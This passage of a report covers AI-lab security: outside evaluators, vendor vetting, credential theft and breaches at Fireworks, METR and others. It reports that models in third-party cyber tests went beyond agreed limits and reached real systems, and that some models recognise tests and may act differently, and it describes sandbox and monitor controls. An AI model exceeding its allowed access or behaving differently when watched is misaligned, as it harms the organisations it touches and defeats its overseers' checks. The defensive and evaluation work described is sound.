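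Irregular was less open about how many customers were affected. On 7 August, a spokesperson declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Irregular later said that by then it had told all the affected labs, which included Google. Security experts criticised its report for leaving out the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

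Irregular said it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". But The Record's article on the report lists only three labs, so Google had probably not commented yet. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality. A vendor with several competing customers can be the only company that knows how far a problem has spread, and its contracts may prevent it from telling the public.

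### Anthropic stops and restarts outside tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Internal tests resumed after a short break, while outside tests of unreleased models had to wait for new rules. Anthropic had restarted those too by 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had spent the spring strengthening its own security, and says this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

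The rules apply to every organisation that tests an unreleased Anthropic model with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for using the model stay outside the sandbox. Testers must confirm both conditions before each evaluation. They also have the model try to break out under close supervision, and check that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target is more likely to go after other targets. During the test, a monitor must end any run that goes beyond the agreed limits.

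Prompts must now give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no connection. If somebody gets the settings wrong and the model can reach the internet, the instruction still applies, but the claim would be false and could lead the model to treat everything it finds as part of the simulation.

Some tests need internet access because real attackers use the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed it in tests that began on 25 July. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the limits the institute had intended, but it had not told them how they could use the connection. The institute's decision to allow access was questionable, but its own security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

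OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, isolates them, handles credentials and reports incidents. Neither company permanently stopped using outside testers.

### Why labs want outside evaluators

A lab that finds a serious problem in its own model may have to delay an expensive product, and the employees who report the problem may be criticising their colleagues' work. An outside evaluator has less to lose by being frank. The public also can't check most of a lab's safety claims, because the evidence includes secrets that would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that outsiders read this material and publish their conclusions. The company compares these outsiders to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect.

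The summer's events strengthen this argument. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. It later decided that its models had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It also came across the fourth incident, which its own search had missed, while putting together transcripts for an outside review by METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. In Anthropic's favour, it published both corrections before METR had finished its investigation.

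Google, by contrast, kept quiet for at least seven weeks after learning about its incidents. It may have been right that the incidents caused no harm, but outsiders could not check.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to be inside a lab, with the same access as employees. Outside firms have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, when the lab may already have been using it internally for months. The safety of that internal use depends partly on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't judge by sending prompts to the model. Some models also recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

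Evaluators can learn a fair amount from documents alone. In March, METR (2026) published a review of an unredacted Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. For another review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. But an evaluator who relies on documents may not know what to ask for. In March, Anthropic could not have sent METR a report on the January incident, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it.

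### What outsiders can see

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six team members have an office, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

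The independent evaluators at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or the design of its models. Anthropic worries that design details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other labs. It says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, if an assessment really requires them, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

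Anthropic has separately agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of the Irregular incidents, and the two organizations can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR is therefore examining both a testing vendor's failure and the lab that hired the vendor.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. The agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November give them less than he promised, and one of the four, Transluce, doesn't have employee-level access. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord.

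The voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September includes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", in Anthropic's words. The phrase could cover anything from a six-person team with company laptops to an auditor who visits once a year. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the accord in connection with their programmes, although one gives much deeper access than the other.

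State measures are harder for a company to abandon. In Illinois, SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028. The access auditors need will depend on what they have to check. Finding out whether a lab followed its own safety plan mostly takes records and interviews, while repeating a test of dangerous abilities takes access to a model. In California, AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Such a register could help a lab avoid disreputable auditors, but enrolment wouldn't give an auditor access to anything.

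### Evaluators as targets for theft

Each evaluator a lab lets in gives a thief another person to bribe or trick and another organisation to break into. Evaluators are especially attractive targets because they may have access to unreleased models, models with safeguards switched off, and records of where a lab's defences are weak. In the spring, a member of the group using Claude Mythos Preview reportedly already had access to Anthropic's models through a job as a contractor.

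In August, METR (2026) described two near-misses of its own. In March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server whose login check had silently stopped working. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 of usage on a developer's models. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive.

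METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use models heavily and produce strange errors. The developer had given METR free credits, so it received no bill, and the key had no spending limit.

In May, somebody tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through a public website. It was meant to hold only results from public models, but also included some sensitive output from private ones. The hackers probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any private data. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw.

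METR had a SOC 2 Type 1 report by the time it published this account, but that kind of audit would not necessarily have caught a researcher's private server or a bug in a new website. METR has since hired a head of security, shut down old systems and separated its public websites from its internal ones.

Like labelling vendors, evaluators can have a conflict of interest when they work for competing labs. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic's decision to withhold the design of its models makes sense. There are few experienced evaluators, so it is difficult to insist that each work for only one lab.

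### Arrangements that try to protect both sides

Having evaluators work on a lab's premises and laptops removes some of these dangers. If the METR researcher in March had been able to use models only through a lab's laptop, the researcher would probably have had no key to leave on a private server. The lab can also log what evaluators open and cut off their access when the project ends. But a lab that controls the laptop may see which files interest an evaluator before the evaluator reaches a conclusion. Clear rules about who may read the logs would reduce that risk.

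Read-only access lets evaluators open files but not change them, so it protects a lab better against sabotage than against leaks. OpenAI escorted the two researchers it admitted in the summer, but escorts would be impractical for a six-person team that stays for months and has its own office.

A lab can also let evaluators send prompts to an unreleased model without giving them a copy. This isn't enough by itself, because evaluators may still hold other sensitive information. METR treats private models' answers and the keys for using those models as sensitive, and keeps both behind internal barriers. Its most sensitive category covers information about training methods, model designs, release dates and internal incidents, much of which could fit into a short email.

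Vetting named people keeps the group small. Anthropic's agreement also separates the six from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see their work. Suppose each of the six had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking something within a year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 0.6 per cent. For 300 labellers, each a tenth as likely to leak, it would be about 3 per cent. A leak from the METR team could do far more harm, though, because its members see much more.

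Secrecy can also undermine an evaluator's independence if the lab decides what to publish. Anthropic can't block METR's findings and can only remove details in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a cut is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing details. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish, so Anthropic could in theory suppress a damaging result. Secrecy is a weaker reason for restricting these evaluators because they see the least.

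METR isn't fully independent of the labs either. It has relied on free credits from a developer whose models it uses, and it showed its account of the two security incidents to several labs before publishing it. METR says their feedback led only to minor changes in wording.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. If it grew to thirty, with the same invented 1 in 1,000 risk for each person, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 0.6 to about 3 per cent, but the team could read five times as much.

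## How labs vet outside workers and limit their access

Suppose a lab hires a data-labelling vendor to find 300 accountants to write rubrics for tax questions. The lab has to decide whether to trust the vendor, how to confirm who the accountants are, what each of them may open, and how to end that access. Labs publish very little about how they do this, so most of the evidence comes from vendors, testing organisations, court cases, and suppliers that had to explain a breach.

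### Choosing the vendor and writing the contract

A buyer usually starts with a questionnaire and asks for evidence such as a SOC 2 report. In 2016 Google published the software behind its own vendor questionnaires, which covered web applications, infrastructure, physical security, and security and privacy programmes. Microsoft requires suppliers that handle personal or confidential data to confirm every year that they meet its data protection rules, and some must hire an independent assessor. These requirements apply to suppliers in general, and there is little public information about what any frontier lab asks of labelling vendors. Evaluation contractors may soon disclose more, since Irregular has promised to share its updated practices for setting up tests.

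Questionnaires and certificates can miss serious weaknesses. Notion, which makes office software, requires its AI providers to meet standards equivalent to SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, but one of them, Fireworks AI, still had two break-ins in October 2026. A practical test might reveal more. The lab could ask the vendor to remove one worker from a trial project, time the removal, and check whether that person's old links and passwords still work.

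A lab's contract with a vendor can forbid subcontracting without permission, let the lab inspect the vendor's systems, and require the vendor to delete material when the project ends. It can also set a deadline for reporting a breach. After its 2025 breach, Mixpanel took 16 days to share the affected data with OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

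Even a much shorter reporting deadline may not prevent a theft. Fireworks noticed somebody misusing its credentials on 6 October 2026 and told Uber on 9 October, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. The attacker had taken Uber's data on 7 October. A 72-hour deadline would not have prevented the theft, even if Fireworks had met it. A lab could ask vendors to report suspicions immediately, but it would then have to deal with more false alarms.

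Each accountant also signs a confidentiality agreement. This may deter people with a career to protect, but it is much less of a threat to someone abroad who signed with a false name.

### Checking who the workers are

In a background check, a company searches criminal records under the applicant's name and sometimes confirms past jobs and degrees. Mercor requires a check, but a former worker on Scale's Remotasks platform recalled that the platform had none. Labs don't generally disclose whether they require checks for labellers or run their own.

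A criminal records check finds only people who have already been caught. If one in ten of the accountants who would leak a document has a record that a check would reveal, rejecting those with records would lower the chance of a leak by about 10 per cent, much less than halving the number of readers would. No published study appears to have measured whether labellers who pass a background check leak less than those who were never checked.

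Vendors also need to confirm that applicants are who they claim to be. An applicant typically photographs an identity document and then their own face, and software compares the two. This is good evidence of who signed up, but someone else could use the account later.

Remote technology jobs provide some of the clearest evidence of how identity checks fail. North Korea earns money by placing IT workers at foreign companies under false identities. A worker applies with a stolen or borrowed American identity, and the employer mails a laptop to an American address. An accomplice there connects it to the internet and installs remote-access software. The worker then logs in from abroad, often China or Russia, while the employer sees an American internet address. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm.

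Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona as part of a scheme that, according to the US Justice Department, used 68 stolen identities to defraud 309 American businesses and earned more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. In a separate case announced in June 2025, prosecutors described jobs at more than 100 companies, including a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. They alleged that someone overseas had opened files at the contractor containing export-controlled technical data.

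Some impostors use a real person's identity with that person's consent. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man, got software jobs at at least 13 companies and let people abroad do the work with his login. The jobs paid him over $970,000, and one involved software for the Federal Aviation Administration. Vong was an American citizen with genuine documents, so checking them would not have exposed the fraud. He received a 15-month sentence in December 2025.

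These cases did not concern labelling vendors, and no frontier lab appears to have confirmed finding a North Korean worker on a labelling project. But labelling work would suit this kind of fraud. Contractors often use their own computers, so an impostor might not need an accomplice to look after a company laptop. Vendors also hire remotely, sometimes within hours. Chatbots have also made it easier to seem qualified. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to pass coding tests and then do the jobs.

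Most of these workers seem to want wages, but the FBI has warned that some also copy their employers' data and threaten to publish it. An impostor on the tax project could do the same with a lab's rubrics.

A vendor can look for accounts that share a computer or bank account, and check that the payee's name matches the worker's. It can also issue hardware keys, small devices that a worker must connect to the computer to log in, but the host of a laptop farm could connect those too. Repeating the face check at random times would be more effective against rented accounts, because the owner would have to stay available throughout the working day. A willing owner might agree to that, though. Repeated checks would also require every contractor to give the vendor more recordings of their face, which would make a breach worse.

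### An employee accused of hiding a recorder

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged one of OpenAI's own engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with secretly trying to record conversations. He had worked there since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Executives often discussed research and product plans in that room, and Alfozan did not have permission to attend those meetings.

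The conference room that an OpenAI employee is accused of bugging had no camera at first, but cameras elsewhere recorded him nearby almost a dozen times in September. OpenAI then added a camera, which recorded him entering the room and checking behind the television, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that he used an office tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Staff later opened an unattended bag and found a similar recorder with his wallet and identification.

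The charge, which is unproven, is for intercepting conversations, not for spying on behalf of a foreign government. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether staff found the device by chance or during a planned sweep, which a company can repeat regularly.

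If the allegation is true, OpenAI's hiring process failed to screen out the person who bugged its executives. Stricter checks on labelling vendors would not have stopped this, and a labeller working from home could not have entered the room. The case undermines the idea that contractors are the main danger because they are outsiders. But a single case can't show which group is more likely to steal, and labs may not have disclosed others.

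Labs also need to consider how much damage each person could do, so controls should depend more on what someone can access than on which company pays them. To take an example with invented numbers, if employees and labellers were equally likely to leak something, but an employee's leak would do 20 times as much harm, a staff of 3,000 would account for as much expected harm as 60,000 labellers.

### Dividing and disguising the work

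A lab can organise the tax project so that no accountant sees all of it. It might divide the material into 20 equal parts, such as inheritance tax or company tax, and let each accountant open only one. A thief with one account would then get 5 per cent of the material. If the thief had *k* randomly chosen accounts, the average share would be about

1 − (1 − 1/20)^*k*

which is 40 per cent for ten accounts. This helps against one dishonest worker, but less against a break-in that exposes many accounts at once.

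Even when a lab divides the work, some people need to see all of it, because a manager has to check that the parts are consistent and somebody has to assemble the finished dataset. Dividing the work can also lower its quality. For example, an accountant who sees only the inheritance questions might not know that the lab wants the model to handle uncertain cases the same way throughout.

The codenames that vendors such as Mercor use to hide a client's identity cost little but are easy to undermine. A manual may still carry the client's branding, as some of Scale's did, and a worker may learn who made a chatbot by asking it. Codenames should be random, so that nobody can guess the next one from the last.

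A lab can trace a leaked document by giving each outside accountant a slightly different copy. If the document has nine places where either of two phrases would do, such as "must" or "has to", the lab can make 2⁹, or 512, versions, which is enough for 300 accountants. But a leak might contain only part of the document, so the lab would need more than nine places. With 20, half the document would contain about ten, which allows 1,024 patterns. If the lab had assigned the versions at random, there would still be about a 25 per cent chance that at least one other accountant's copy matched the leaked half.

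Workers can easily defeat traceable copies, which are worded slightly differently for each account, if they know about them. Two workers could compare their copies and mix the wording, or one could ask a chatbot to rewrite the document. A match identifies the account but not necessarily who used it, so the lab might accuse someone whose password was stolen. Changing a rubric's wording could also affect how people grade with it. Labs do not appear to have disclosed whether they use this method with labellers.

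### Limiting what each account can open

Under least privilege, a new account starts with no access, and an administrator adds only the permissions the person's task requires. The system checks those permissions on every request. For example, an accountant might be able to open the inheritance rubrics until the end of March, but never the medical ones. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers' sandboxes follow the same principle.

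Permissions tend to accumulate. People change projects and keep their old access, or a busy manager gives a whole team the same broad role. A lab can reduce this problem by making permissions expire unless somebody renews them, but it then has to make sure managers don't approve every renewal without looking.

A locked-down remote desktop keeps files off the worker's computer. The worker's laptop displays the screen of a machine that the lab or vendor runs, and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. An administrator can turn off copying and pasting, printing, downloads and most websites, so the worker can't simply save 10,000 rubrics to a USB stick.

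An accountant using a remote desktop can still photograph the screen. A 20-kilobyte rubric is about 3,000 words, which might take ten photographs. Malicious software on the laptop could also record the screen and the worker's passwords. Remote desktops add cost and can be slow, and accountants would need their spreadsheets and reference works installed on the remote machine.

Mercor has said that many of its customers have contractors work on the customer's own platform, but those platforms don't necessarily prevent copying. OpenAI supplies its outside assessors with devices, which gives it much more control than it would have over a labeller's home computer.

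Labs also have to limit how long credentials work. An ordinary key works until its owner cancels it. With short-lived credentials, a person or program proves its identity to a central service and receives a token that expires, perhaps after an hour. The token includes its expiry time and a digital signature that reveals any change to that time. A thief who copied a one-hour token at a random moment would have, on average, 30 minutes to use it.

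Many ordinary keys last for years. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed keys, reported that 64 per cent of the valid secrets it found in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). At a steady rate, only about 12 per cent would have stopped working each year. GitGuardian benefits if companies worry about old keys, but a company may plausibly delay cancelling a key because it doesn't know which of its programs would fail.

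Thieves can still use long-lived keys months after a breach. Credentials stolen in the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 appeared on the dark web in August, according to Autodesk (2026), a software company named in the stolen data. One-hour tokens stolen in March would have expired by then. Autodesk found no sign that the attack had affected its own systems.

Short-lived credentials protect a lab less well if an attacker remains inside the supplier's system, because the attacker may be able to request new tokens just as the supplier's own programs do. A lab can also make a credential work only from the supplier's network, but this fails if the attacker is using that network.

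Suppliers can also hold keys from many customers in one place. In May 2026, attackers got into an Amazon cloud account belonging to Braintrust, a company whose software helps customers evaluate AI systems. According to SecurityWeek, the account probably gave them access to keys that customers used to reach AI models. Braintrust told customers about the incident a day after discovering it and advised all of them to replace the company-wide keys they used in its service.

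### What customers lost through Fireworks

Fireworks AI runs and trains open models for more than 10,000 customers, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). In the first of its October break-ins, an attacker used internal Fireworks credentials to read settings for customers' evaluation jobs, including keys and tokens that customers had stored there. Fireworks has not explained how the attacker got the credentials.

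Its first bulletin reported no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' models or datasets. A later update revealed the attacker had reached datasets and incomplete models in a limited number of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. It isn't clear whether anyone could run the incomplete models, but the theft shows a lab's weights could be at risk on a supplier's machines.

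Uber had built a separate cloud storage area for Fireworks' work, and the stolen credentials couldn't open Uber's other systems. But the area contained drivers' names, addresses, dates of birth and images of driving licences. The theft affected at least 16,236 drivers, and the true number is probably higher because several states have not published figures.

Uber told Iowa's attorney general that it had switched on alerts for the storage area, but none went off because the attacker used valid credentials and existing data flows. An alert for unusually large downloads might have worked if the attacker copied files much faster than Fireworks normally did, but an attacker who copied them slowly could have avoided it.

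The damage at Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, spread further. Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only key to some of its storage. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), the storage contained records of users' coding sessions, mostly from 2025, and some included credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those credentials to enter other Cursor tools, which held archived code, support data and more credentials.

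On 29 October, the attacker used an internal Cursor credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor had already cancelled the Fireworks key, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, but the attacker no longer needed it. The extension was available for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. It tried to give the attacker remote access to their computers, but a key step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most of them, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

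Uber's and Cursor's keys each opened only storage meant for Fireworks. The bigger problem was what the companies kept there. If Cursor had deleted session records after 90 days, most of the stolen records would have been gone before the theft. Removing credentials from the records would have blocked the attacker's route to the other tools. Uber could perhaps have deleted each licence image once Fireworks had processed it.

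Access inside Fireworks may have been too broad. The company later removed unnecessary elevated privileges and made unauthorised credentials harder to create, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026).

In the second break-in, on 24 October, an attacker reached Fireworks' development machines through another company that hosted them. The attacker obtained customers' conversations with Notion's AI, affecting about 1 per cent of Notion's users, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. Companies often protect development machines less strictly than the systems customers use, so keeping real conversations off them is safer.

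David (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused the losses at all three customers. None of the three is a frontier lab, but a lab that shared conversations or training data with a supplier in the same way would face similar risks.

### Monitoring people at work

At least one lab has monitored its own staff with software like Insightful, which Mercor's contractors run. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI had told its tutors to install a similar program, Hubstaff, in some cases on their personal computers, and that some tutors objected.

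This software can reveal that a worker has opened a forbidden website, pasted in a chatbot's answer or billed for time away from the computer. It can also help a vendor find rented accounts, for instance by showing that the same person seems to be working in two countries at once. Screenshots show investigators what a worker saw. But the software can't detect a phone pointed at the screen, and workers may be able to turn it off, as the retail specialist at Mercor did to meet her deadlines.

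False alarms are also a problem because theft is rare. Suppose a vendor monitors 30,000 contractors and three of them are stealing. If the software flags two of them and 1 per cent of everyone else, managers will receive about 302 alerts, 300 of them about honest people. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take about 75 hours, and a hurried manager might dismiss the two about thieves.

The screenshots are worth stealing, since a single image might show both a lab's rubric and the kind of private details that contractors suing Mercor allege Insightful recorded. A vendor can reduce the risk by keeping fewer images. If Mercor's contractors produced 850,000 screenshots a week, as in the earlier illustration, deleting each one after a week instead of a year would reduce the number stored from about 44 million to 850,000.

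Workers also object to monitoring software for reasons besides privacy. Many have no guaranteed hours, and software that counts activity can record reading or thinking as idle time. Contractors have sued vendors over unpaid waiting time, and shorter deadlines have made some tasks harder to finish. Workers who could lose a project overnight also can't easily refuse to have the software on their own computers.

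These complaints matter for security as well as fairness. If contractors have to switch off monitoring to meet a deadline, the vendor is teaching them to get round its controls. People who feel cheated by a vendor may also be more willing to leak its secrets.

Vendors have good reasons to keep some record of the work. They pay people they have never met for hours worked at home, and rented accounts and chatbot-written submissions are real problems. A record can also help an honest contractor in a dispute about pay. Monitoring only a locked-down remote desktop seems like a reasonable compromise. It would cover the lab's files without recording the rest of the worker's computer, although the vendor would have to pay for the remote machines.

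Monitoring how people use keys is less intrusive still. The thieves who stole METR's key used about $28,600 of credits a day on average. If they had used credits at a steady rate, an alert set at $10,000 a day would have gone off on the first day. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR had no way to cap spending on its keys at the time. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and worked to reduce false alarms. It has also clarified its rules for employees and contractors about putting its credentials or data on outside devices.

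### Ending access and responding to a breach

When an accountant leaves the tax project, the vendor has to close their account, end their open sessions, cancel their tokens, and remove them from chat channels and shared folders. This is easier if one central login controls all of these, but closing that login won't disable a document link that anyone can open or a separate key the accountant copied.

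The number of former workers who still have access depends on how many leave and how long it takes to revoke their access. If five workers leave each day and the vendor takes 30 days to revoke each one's access, about 150 former workers will have access at any time. If it takes one day, only about five will. Labs and vendors rarely disclose how quickly they revoke access.

Cancelling a whole project is harder because everyone leaves at once, and some may be angry. Closing access before announcing the cancellation is safer, but people may then learn that their work has ended when they can't log in. A vendor could treat them better by paying them for a notice period after closing their access. The vendor can't erase what they remember or retrieve files they have already copied.

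A lab also needs to be able to cut off an entire vendor. Uber disconnected Fireworks on the day it learned of the first break-in, two days after the theft. Notion learned on 2 November that the second break-in had affected it and disconnected Fireworks the next day, ten days after the attack. David recommends practising the disconnection before an emergency. A rehearsal would also show which of the lab's programs stop working without the vendor.

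After cutting off the vendor, the lab should replace every credential the attacker could have seen, including any in shared files. It also needs records of what anyone read or copied, and should be cautious about the vendor's first account of the damage. Finally, it has to decide whether to resume the project. Meta and OpenAI chose differently after the Mercor breach, and neither appears to have published its rules for deciding.

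The table matches the main incidents with the controls most likely to have stopped them. The matches are this report's inferences, since many investigations remain private and some allegations are unproven.

| Incident | Control most likely to have stopped it (author's inference) | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Open documents at Scale AI and Surge AI | Access limited to named accounts, with quick removal of people who leave | An approved worker could copy the files |
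| Spam in Scale's work for Google | Repeated identity checks and review before payment | The owner of a rented account could pass the checks |
| Competitors' secrets at risk from Meta's stake in Scale | A contract that lets customers leave and have their data deleted if ownership changes | Managers would remember what they knew |
| Personal details in conversations seen by Meta's contractors | Removing details that the task doesn't require | A filter could miss some |
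| Google contractor's alleged screenshots | A remote desktop that blocks screenshots | The contractor could photograph the screen |
| Former Scale manager's alleged downloads | Blocking transfers to personal accounts | He could copy information by hand |
| Mixpanel breach | Logins that require a hardware key | An attacker could steal a session that was already open |
| Mercor breach | Use of a fixed, older version of LiteLLM | The older version could have its own security flaws |
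| Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview | Checking each account's permission for each model | An approved user could share a login |
| Models reaching real systems during Irregular's tests | Blocking internet access and checking the block before each test | Some tests require internet access |
| Theft of METR's key | A spending limit on the key | Heavy but legitimate use could require a high limit |
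| Uber data stolen through Fireworks | Deleting licence images once Fireworks had processed them | The attacker could take newly added images |
| Cursor's tampered extension | Removing credentials from records before sharing them | A filter could miss one |
| Notion conversations stolen through Fireworks | Keeping customers' conversations off development machines | The attacker could reach the main systems instead |
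| Recorder found at OpenAI | A locked meeting room with a camera and regular sweeps | Somebody invited to a meeting could carry a recorder |
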